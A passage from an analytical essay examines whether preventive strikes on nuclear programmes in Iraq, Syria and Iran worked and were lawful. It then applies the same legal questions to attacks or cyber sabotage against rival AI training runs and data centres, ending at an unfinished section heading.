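Two American political scientists criticised the raid within months. Kenneth Waltz argued in a 1981 paper that it had made Arab states more determined to get nuclear weapons and would make them more secretive. Waltz had less reason than most to want the raid to work, because he was unusually relaxed about proliferation. He thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons was better than the alternatives, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009). Richard Betts, who was not known for such views, predicted in September 1981 that interest in the bomb would rise across the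 Arab world. Neither could have known about Jafar's release or the secret plants.

Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), went further and wrote that there was no evidence that the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb. He argued that Osirak would have led nowhere if it had been left standing. He said that Iraq had made no move to build a plant that could separate enough plutonium, though the shielded laboratory from Italy was at least a first step. Betts also thought that Saddam might have had a weapon if he had waited another year to invade Kuwait, which is much sooner than Jafar estimated.

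Reiter argues that if Israel had not attacked, the people monitoring the reactor would have caught any attempt to make plutonium, and France would then have cut off the fuel. France might also have switched to Caramel once it was on the market. By the end of 1981, France had decided to supply only Caramel to a rebuilt reactor. Some writers credit the raid with that decision, but Reiter finds no solid evidence for this and suggests instead that François Mitterrand, who became president that May, was stricter than his predecessors.

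Reiter also makes an argument that holds even if Osirak was as productive as Israel feared and the inspectors as easy to fool. In 1991 Iraq still had not fully worked out how to build the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core or the device that starts the chain reaction, both of which a plutonium bomb would have needed. Without the raid, a smaller staff with less money would have had to solve those problems sooner than the enlarged programme did. This argument counters Hamza's date of 1990 and weakens Pollack's argument. It is less decisive against Tamsett, because Iraqi engineers who did not have to learn enrichment could have spent more time on the weapon itself.

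The critics also have to explain why Saddam would have been content with an inspected reactor. Citing captured Iraqi records, Ramberg reports that Saddam repeatedly told aides in private between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. He might have started a secret programme even without the raid, once he saw that Osirak could not give him a bomb. Reiter accepts this possibility but argues that the raid probably made the secret programme start sooner.

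The crash programme of 1990 is also a reason not to trust safeguards too much. Iraq was prepared to seize fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, even though inspectors would have noticed the loss. If Osirak had survived, Iraq might have held up to 24 kilograms of French bomb-grade fuel by then instead of 12, unless France had first switched to low-enriched Caramel fuel. That is probably a better argument for the raid than the one about plutonium, but stopping the fuel deliveries by any means would have had the same effect.

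The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) reduced the dispute to a technical judgement, arguing that anyone who thinks the raid slowed Iraq down has to compare the risk from a reactor under safeguards with the risk from a secret enrichment programme. He preferred the reactor, which seems right on the evidence about plutonium, since the secret programme could make more bomb material and nobody was monitoring it.

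### What Iraqi sources added

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion. Her paper *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite what she calls gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

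Her account of the years before the raid is the most damaging to the case for it. She describes the programme as "both directionless and disorganized", with no consistent orders from the top and no facilities free of outside inspection. Iraq meant to use Osirak for learning, so that it could later run a larger reactor outside safeguards. In her counterfactual, the programme would have continued without clear direction for some time without the raid. This fits with the private remarks Ramberg describes, since a ruler can want a weapon for years without organising anyone to build it. But her account also partly supports the raid's defenders, because Israel destroyed the reactor where Iraqi engineers were going to learn how to make plutonium.

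Her witnesses had a motive to date the weapons programme to after June 1981, because that makes Israel responsible for it and clears Iraq of having broken the treaty before then. But their dates fit what is known of the enrichment work, and Lewis notes that the scientists he discusses all traced it to the days after the attack.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with only a few facilities may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a supplier. A state that can already make its own bomb material can rebuild quickly, and its scientists and officials have an interest in continuing. For states in between, the effects are mixed, because an attack makes a bomb more costly but also more attractive as a deterrent.

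She presents this as a hypothesis, and Iraq does not fit it easily. Iraq could not make bomb material in 1981, and France would not replace the reactor, so Iraq seems close to the kind of state that the hypothesis would expect to give up. But it had oil money, and the raid had given its leader a new reason to continue. The hypothesis may also need to account for how much the target's ruler wants the bomb and can spend on it.

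### Attacks on other programmes

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and about 2012 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. Allied bombers hit a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in November 1943 and set back production by a few months. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. Only two were surprise attacks on a country the attacker was not already fighting, and Israel carried out both, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

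Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, so researchers have more to work with when they also count attacks that states planned and then abandoned. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi, for instance, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made this more likely. They found that it depended on how threatening the target seemed, with little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation held attackers back. According to the journal version, the risk was higher when the two states had a violent history, the target had a highly autocratic government, or their foreign policies conflicted.

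That study explains why states attack. It addresses whether attacks work only indirectly, by showing why this is hard to determine. Attackers choose hostile autocracies whose bombs they fear, and some of those governments would have continued pursuing a bomb anyway. When one of them speeds up its program after an attack, the attack may have caused it, or the attacker may have been right about its intentions. *Attacking the Atom*, a separate study of the consequences by Kreps and Fuhrmann, found no uniform effect on proliferation.

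Ford concluded that such a strike gains time and attention only once. Fuhrmann argues that a second strike would be harder if the state had many sites, because no single loss would hold up the whole effort. In 1981, Iraq had one building whose loss could do so.

### Motive and secrecy

Nobody has settled whether the raid delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, or by how many years. The evidence that it strengthened Saddam's motive is firmer and does not depend on Hamza. That evidence includes Jafar's release and the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion. The New Statesman quotes the report's finding that the bombing "spurred Saddam to build up Iraq's military to confront Israel" in the early 1980s.

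The raid also made the programme harder to see. It destroyed Osirak but gave Saddam a stronger reason to build a bomb, in places that neither Israel nor inspectors were watching. According to Woodward, Israeli intelligence was convinced that the strike had ended the programme. Braut-Hegghammer warns of this false sense of security. This mattered in 1991, when coalition aircraft bombed the nuclear sites they knew about but missed much of the rest, so inspectors on the ground had to find and destroy what remained.

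## What did the later attacks on Syria and Iran show?

Iraq built Osirak in the open and moved its weapons work into secret plants only after Israel bombed the reactor. Syria hid its reactor from the beginning, but a single air raid destroyed it. Iran let inspectors into its main plants, but it spread the work over many sites and put some of it under mountains. It has been through two bombing campaigns, and as of December 2026 no outsider can say where its most highly enriched uranium is.

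### How Israel found the Syrian reactor

In spring 2004 American intelligence traced communications between North Korea and al-Kibar, a site in the desert of Syria's Deir ez-Zor region. Unit 8200, which had followed the Osirak contractors' telexes, put the site on its watch list. Hans Rühle, a former planning chief at the German defence ministry, later wrote that Syria had banned telephones and radios there and used messengers, which is hard to reconcile with the traced communications. He also wrote that American satellites had photographed the construction in 2003 and that nobody had thought it unusual. Rühle did not name his sources.

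According to press accounts based on anonymous officials, the breakthrough came from a laptop. Mossad agents broke into a senior Syrian official's London hotel room in December 2006 and put spying software on the computer. They found blueprints and hundreds of photographs of the building at different stages of construction. One showed Chon Chibu, a North Korean nuclear official, with the head of Syria's atomic energy agency. In August 2007 Israeli commandos reportedly brought back soil with traces of nuclear activity.

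The photographs showed that the building was a reactor, but the evidence that Syria wanted it for weapons was circumstantial. Analysts identified it as a gas-graphite reactor of the North Korean type, the plutonium-producing kind that Iraq had first asked France for. North Korea had tested a bomb in 2006, and Syria had not told the IAEA about the reactor. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush wrote in his memoir that he refused because the intelligence did not definitively show that the plant was part of a weapons programme. In 1979, American analysts had similarly known what Iraq was building but not what it had decided to do with it.

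Israel destroyed the building just after midnight on 6 September 2007.

### Why Israel kept quiet

Syria could hit back in ways that Iraq could not in 1981. Yadlin points out in the INSS assessment that Syria shared a border with Israel, was poised for war, and had missiles and chemical weapons. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, feared that bombing the reactor would start a war. But Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, was sure that Assad would not react if Israel acted covertly and did not publicise the attack.

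Dagan bet that Assad would care most about not looking weak. If neither side admitted that there had been a reactor, Assad would have nothing to avenge in public. Olmert asked Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further action, and that Olmert would play the incident down if Assad did too. Assad then said that Israel had hit an empty, unfinished military complex. His vice-president said it was a research centre for dry lands, which the centre denied. Yadlin calls this "room for denial" and says it saved Assad from having to retaliate or even denounce the attack.

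Syria knew who had attacked it despite the silence. American media reported the raid within days, and on 19 September Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, congratulated Olmert on it. But the US government waited seven months to confirm the raid, and Israel waited until March 2018.

Yadlin headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, so he is judging an operation he took part in. One case also cannot show that Assad would have gone to war if Israel had boasted. Still, events went as Dagan predicted. Yadlin adds that foreign governments were supportive, partly because of Israel's silence and partly because North Korea had supplied the reactor, Syria had hidden it from the IAEA, and Israel had told its key allies beforehand.

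Keeping quiet also had drawbacks. A government that will not admit to an attack cannot openly use it to warn others, as Begin did. Syria used the time to bury the wreckage under tons of soil, and the IAEA did not confirm until 2011 that the building had been a reactor. After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria opened more sites to inspectors. In 2026, 19 years after the raid, it emerged that Syria still held 27 tons of nuclear material linked to the reactor. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the IAEA's board, commended the new government for helping to resolve questions that had been open for fifteen years.

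Syria never rebuilt the reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to credit the raid alone. Yadlin's best argument for the raid is that Islamic State, which captured the area around the site during the war, could have got hold of bomb material there. That assumes Syria would have finished the reactor and kept the material nearby, but even a small chance of Islamic State getting it would be a strong reason for the raid.

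### The attacks on Iran

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Saboteurs had damaged centrifuges at Natanz years earlier with the Stuxnet computer worm, but nobody had bombed Iran's enrichment plants before. Fordow lies too deep inside a mountain for Israel's bombs to reach, so Israel needed American help to attack it.

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The agency's June report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), lists seven that held nuclear material and were affected by the attacks. Three were enrichment plants, one at Fordow and two at Natanz, and the other four, at Isfahan, converted uranium or made fuel. The attacks also hit an unfinished reactor at Khondab, the target most like Osirak. Thirteen facilities were unharmed, and the remaining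 one was a new enrichment plant whose location the agency did not know.

American officials contradicted each other about the damage. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated in a classified report that the strikes had set Iran back "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. Unnamed officials told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact, but that now looks wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 of them, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think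 tank says* (2025).

Later intelligence estimates fell between the extremes. Before June 2025, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By these estimates, the attacks added about six months. Gabbard's "years" can still be right, because she was talking about rebuilding three industrial sites. Iran would not need to do all of that rebuilding to make a first bomb if it could get at the uranium it had already enriched.

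The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, two days after Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva. The two attackers said they were targeting Iran's military infrastructure, its nuclear and missile programmes and its security forces, and both called for new leadership in Iran, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader.

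The nuclear programme suffered less this time. The IAEA used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. It also found a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. Because Bushehr is a working power station, a direct hit on its reactor would have risked the fallout that Begin had cited as his reason for bombing Osirak early.

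After two months of war, US agencies had not changed their estimate of nine months to a year. Reuters' sources said this was partly because the US had concentrated on Iran's leaders, its arms industry and other conventional military targets. Some analysts also thought that few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy.

Iraq and Syria had barely responded when they were attacked, but Iran fired on Israel, American bases and neighbouring states, hit commercial data centres, and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's energy supplies. A truce in April led to a June memorandum that would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes. The truce collapsed on 8 July.

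### What outsiders know in December 2026

The IAEA's last figures for Iran's uranium are for 13 June 2025, the day the first bombs fell. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, mostly at low levels, but with 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. No other Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons has made uranium of that grade. The 60 percent uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms each. The agency also gives a figure of ten.

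Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium before the attacks, but they have verified none of it since. The agency believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles might have been moving uranium, clearing rubble, or doing something else.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

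Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but cancelled them on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued. Inspectors visited Bushehr in early June, then had no access to any site in the following quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that they returned only to Bushehr in the quarter after that. Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

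The board has been slow to penalise this. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The four governments used that statement to introduce a resolution to report Iran in September. Gruemm's worry that detection deters nobody without punishment applies here too.

Talks between Iran and the United States had stalled over Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium by 21 November, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). That month, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

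### Why enrichment survives bombing

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were each one large building that took years to build and relied on foreign suppliers. An enrichment programme uses thousands of small centrifuges, which a state can divide among several halls. Yadlin wrote in 2018 that Israel's enemies had learned from the two raids to build programmes that are harder to attack. He may overstate how much the raids influenced Iran's choice of centrifuges, since that choice also depended on what technology Iran could get. But Iran's decision to put a plant inside a mountain suggests that it was preparing for the possibility of being bombed.

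Enriched uranium is easy to hide. Iran's stock enriched to 60 percent weighs less than half a tonne and is far less radioactive than spent reactor fuel. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of Iran's programme, told Reuters that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, and that this was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

Most of the enrichment work on that material is already done. Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of uranium-235 for every 993 heavier ones. To reach 60 percent, a plant must remove about 988 of the 993. To reach 90 percent, it must remove only about 4 more. A small hall of centrifuges could therefore finish a job that took large plants years. Iraq's crash programme of 1990 planned to use only about 50 centrifuges for a similar last step. Iran has more uranium than Iraq had, at a lower grade, so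 it would need more machines, but probably far fewer than 22,000.

Nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran has left. In February 2021, the IAEA lost access to the workshops that made and tested them, so Iran could have stored machines that inspectors never counted. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published five months after the June attacks, names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site for rebuilding the whole process, from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium.

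Iran has already started rebuilding elsewhere. By November 2025, it was putting up a new building at Taleghan 2, a site from its old weapons project that Israel had struck in 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* identifies a possible explosives test chamber inside the building.

Killing engineers can remove expertise that bombing cannot. Israel has assassinated leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, the former inspector who runs the institute, thinks this has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. He means the practical skill of people who have done the work before, which a successor cannot learn just by reading their files.

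### Whether the attacks bought time

Supporters of the attacks can point to Iran's loss of centrifuges, scientists and plants. The institute found "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan after June 2025. In May 2026 it concluded that the strikes had also badly set back Iran's work on the weapon itself (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The setback to weapon work may matter more, because Iran already has the uranium but has never shown that it can make a working bomb. US agencies and the IAEA think Iran stopped designing a warhead in 2003, although Israel says it secretly kept key parts of the effort.

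By the intelligence estimate, the attacks added six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but the extra time is useful only if someone notices that Iran has started. Before the attacks, inspectors would probably have detected within weeks that Iran was moving its 60-percent-enriched uranium to a secret plant, whereas now they might never find out.

The bombing was only one reason for this. Iran had been restricting what inspectors could see since 2021, and it could let them return at any time. But the attacks gave it a reason to refuse that other states may find hard to dismiss, since a report on which halls survived and where the uranium is would also help anyone planning another attack. In February, less than four weeks before the second campaign began, Iran told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations".

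It is plausible that the attacks increased Iran's desire for a bomb, but there is less evidence for this than for the same claim about Iraq, which is supported by Jafar's release and the testimony of several scientists. Iran still says that it does not want nuclear weapons, and no comparable evidence has come out of its programme. Its leaders have seen one attack begin on the day of a planned inspection and another two days after a round of talks. They may conclude that inspections and talks did not protect them, but also that Israel and the United States would detect an attempt to build a bomb and attack again.

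| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One reactor that mattered | One reactor, with other linked sites | 22 declared facilities, including four enrichment plants |
| Visibility before the attack | Open construction, with inspectors and French technicians on site | Hidden from inspectors; found by spies | Main plants inspected; centrifuge workshops closed to inspectors since 2021 |
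| Confidence about purpose | Disputed | High that it was a reactor, lower that it was for weapons | High that Iran could enrich for a bomb; no proof that it had decided to build one |
| Need for repeated attack | None on the reactor, but Iraq built secret plants | None | A second campaign within nine months, with the uranium still missing |

Darya Dolzikova, a nuclear analyst, wrote after the first American strikes that military action alone could only roll back Iran's programme "by degrees" (Savill and Dolzikova, in *RUSI Experts React to US Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). An attacker who accepts this has to be ready to strike again. Officials including Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, have argued that the 2026 war made further strikes easier by destroying air defences that Iran would need if it rushed to build a bomb. Weaker air defences help only against sites the attacker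 can find and reach. American officials have considered sending ground troops to remove the uranium believed to be in the Isfahan tunnels.

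## Is it lawful to attack a programme before it is a threat?

The law on preventive attacks has changed much less since 1981 than governments' reactions to them suggest. That year Israel told the UN Security Council that bombing Osirak was lawful self-defence, and all fifteen members, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran for the second time, in 2026, several Western governments supported them and others declined to say whether the attack was legal.

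### The rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions in *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre. A state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation under Chapter VII, or in self-defence.

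Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how literally to read this. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, as summarised by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions. Some lawyers think a state must wait until an attack has happened. Others would let it act against an imminent attack, and a few would let it act against threats that may arise later. He says most international lawyers find this last position, preventive self-defence, "legally untenable".

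The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers take this to require that the threatened attack be imminent and that force be necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives have failed or would be useless, as Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) explains. The response must also be proportionate.

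### Israel's case and Resolution 487

According to the UN Security Council's record, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued on 12 June 1981 that the attack on the Osirak reactor was self-defence. He said diplomacy had failed, the reactor would be running within weeks and no state had to wait for a nuclear attack. He added that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused to sign even an armistice, so it could not claim the protections of peace while reserving the right to wage war.

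Blum told the Security Council that Iraq could have acquired a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-1980s, so by his timetable an Iraqi nuclear attack was not imminent.

Blum also relied on a 1952 lecture by Humphrey Waldock, who by 1981 was president of the International Court of Justice. Waldock had said that making a state let its assailant strike first would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter". A week later an Iraqi delegate read out the parts Blum had omitted, as the UN Security Council's record of 19 June shows. Waldock had written that a state facing a grave menace must first take it to the UN. It could act alone only if the attack was "manifestly imminent" and the UN's response was obstructed, delayed or inadequate. He had also tied the exception to "the strict doctrine of the Caroline". The full passage supports pre-emption, but it weakens Israel's case for bombing an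 unfinished reactor.

The UN Security Council (1981) adopted Resolution 487 that day by fifteen votes to none. It condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations" and recognised Iraq's claim to redress. It also told Israel to refrain from such attacks or threats in future and to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Blum said that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

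The resolution contained no sanctions. Iraq's foreign minister blamed the American veto, and the Soviet, Tunisian and Ugandan delegates said they had wanted a stronger one. Uganda's delegate had also wanted the Council to call the raid an act of aggression. He voted for the resolution anyway, partly because he read it as rejecting Israel's idea of self-defence.

The American position was narrower than the vote suggests. Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick told the Council that the raid broke the Charter because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reasoning, the raid might have been lawful if Israel had exhausted them. But a broader statement of the American view, which Just Security quotes, says that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not enough to justify force, and that there was no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack.

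### Whether tolerance became law

The raid can be a precedent in law, and not just in Israeli policy, only if other states accept that the law permits such attacks. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that silence, or an expression of "understanding", is not acceptance. The ban on force is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that a new exception would need nearly every state to agree.

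Few governments protested in public about the 2007 strike on Syria, but they had no legal claim to accept or reject, because Israel had not claimed a legal right to carry it out and Syria denied that there had been a reactor. Gill suggests that the strike might be excusable even if it was unlawful. He thinks governments may tolerate such an attack when there is almost no chance of a negotiated settlement and the attacker uses no more force than the emergency requires. He doubts that the June 2025 attack on Iran qualified, because talks were continuing and the bombing went well beyond the nuclear programme.

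Western governments were more openly tolerant in 2026. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes the leaders of Canada and Australia supporting the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the law but called it "justified for global security". Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it. Most international lawyers who commented thought it illegal.

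*The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) recounts that on 11 March 2026 the Security Council voted 13–0, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking neighbours such as Bahrain. The Council thus censured a state whose nuclear sites had been bombed, though in 1981 it had condemned Israel for bombing a reactor in Iraq. This difference is weak evidence that the law has changed, because Iran's attacks on its neighbours raised a separate legal question and the United States could have vetoed any condemnation of itself.

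The attackers' legal arguments are better evidence. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". It argues that the war was part of an armed conflict with Iran that had never ended, so no new justification was needed. Israel made a similar argument. Critics reply that there had been a ceasefire since June 2025, and that a state of conflict does not make each new attack lawful. Whoever is right, the United States did not base its case on a right to attack programmes early. Its argument also would not help a government that wanted to bomb a data centre in a country it was at peace with.

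### The last chance to act

The best legal defence of acting early depends on when the defender will lose its last chance to stop an attack, rather than on when the attack will come. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed this test in 2003 and applied it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The opponent must be capable of attacking and irrevocably committed to doing so, and the defender must be about to lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, he considers the strike preventive and unlawful without the Security Council's approval.

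Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for this approach, because a state may not survive waiting. In a footnote to its memorandum, the State Department argues that the last effective chance to protect people from a rogue regime's nuclear attack comes before the regime has the weapon. Schmitt would relax the capability requirement if an opponent was likely to get a bomb soon and could then hide it out of reach. He also thinks leaders who keep threatening to destroy another country should bear the risk of being taken at their word. Even so, he found reasonable arguments both for and against the legality of Israel's attack in June 2025. Before the second campaign, he and two colleagues concluded that no similar justification existed.

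The Osirak strike fails Schmitt's test. If Begin was right that striking the reactor once it was running would spread fallout, June 1981 was his last chance to bomb it, but France could still have cut off the fuel. Iraq also had no bomb, and there was no evidence that it had committed itself to using one.

Gill objects that if a state may act against an attack that might come at some unknown time, self-defence becomes "virtually synonymous with preventive war". He has a point, because any state whose rival is growing stronger can say that it is running out of time to act. The attacker also decides for itself how much time is left, often on secret evidence. Begin's estimate for Iraq differed by years from that of his own head of military intelligence. Schmitt's conditions of intent and capability provide most of the limit on force, and lawyers who relax both leave little of that limit.

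### Whether training a model can be an attack

Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. Models have become far more capable since they wrote, but their conclusion does not depend on capability, because a state that trains a powerful model has not thereby attacked anyone or committed itself to doing so.

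It is easy to argue that the window for stopping a training run is closing, since the developer can copy the weights once they exist. The other two conditions are much harder to meet. The legal case would be strongest if a hostile government had announced an attack, was training a model to carry it out, and could use the model within days of finishing. Without such evidence, the state striking the training run would be relying on its rival's capacity to do harm, which the United States rejected as a justification in 1981.

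Supporters of sabotage use "imminent" more loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to threaten AI projects that they perceive as "imminent threats to their survival". A rival could be weeks from a decisive technological lead without planning to attack anyone, and the law of self-defence gives no right to stop a state from getting ahead. The law also fits accidents badly. If a developer lost control of a model that then harmed people abroad, the damage could be enormous without being an armed attack by a state.

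### Data centres as targets

A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs how states fight once a war has begun. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A data centre can therefore be a lawful target in an illegal war, and its military uses do not make it lawful to start a war by bombing it.

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that any armed forces had used them.

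Under that analysis, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. The building itself must serve military operations or be almost certain to do so. A data centre therefore does not qualify merely because its owner has a contract with an army, or because it once trained a model that armed forces now use. If the attacker is in doubt, the prevailing view is that it must treat the building as civilian.

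During a war, a data centre could be a lawful target if it was training or updating a model for the enemy's armed forces, but not merely because an army might later buy the commercial model it was training. This distinction can be hard to apply. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's commercial AI tools in the 2026 war, so an opponent might argue that the military would use the next version too.

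Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker should count that damage and call off the attack if the civilian harm would be excessive. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as those in a hospital that loses services it needs. Fewer people probably depend on a building used only for training than on an ordinary cloud data centre, but many AI data centres also run finished models for customers.

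Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls Iran's strikes likely war crimes. SMEX, a campaign group, says data centres should never be lawful targets.

### Cyber sabotage

A state could also sabotage a run without bombing anything. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as a use of force, nor would most other cyber operations. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically wrecked centrifuges, but no state has made that claim. By the same logic, malware that burned out chips would come closer to force than malware that deleted saved weights.

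A cyber operation that falls short of force can still be unlawful intervention if it coerces another state over matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that whether an operation is coercive depends largely on its intended outcome. An operation meant to make China give up a national AI policy would look coercive, while a narrow one against a particular set of data might not. They conclude that carefully designed sabotage of Chinese AI data might not break any rule, though they do not advocate it. China could use the same reasoning to sabotage American training runs. The answer could also depend on whether a run belongs to a state or a private company.

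### What a treaty would change

No treaty bans training an AI model. Iraq, by contrast, had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, so Israel could accuse it of breaking a legal promise. But the treaty also recognised Iraq's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the head of the IAEA said that inspectors had found no violation. Even a proven violation would not have entitled Israel to bomb the reactor.

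Some proposals for governing AI include a treaty that members would uphold by force if necessary. Such a treaty could define which training runs are forbidden and specify who decides whether one is under way, so that an attacker would no longer be the sole judge. It could also supply consent, the first of the three exceptions to the ban on force, if members agreed in advance to enforcement on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty similarly allows the union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A government might still withdraw its consent shortly before a strike, and lawyers would then dispute whether its earlier promise was enough to make the strike lawful.

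States outside the treaty would not have consented to its terms. Its members could not give themselves a right to bomb a non-member's data centre, because obligations under the UN Charter override those in any other treaty. Unless they could show self-defence, they would need the Security Council's authorisation, which China and the United States can each veto.

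## Who has proposed disrupting a rival's AI training, and on what grounds?

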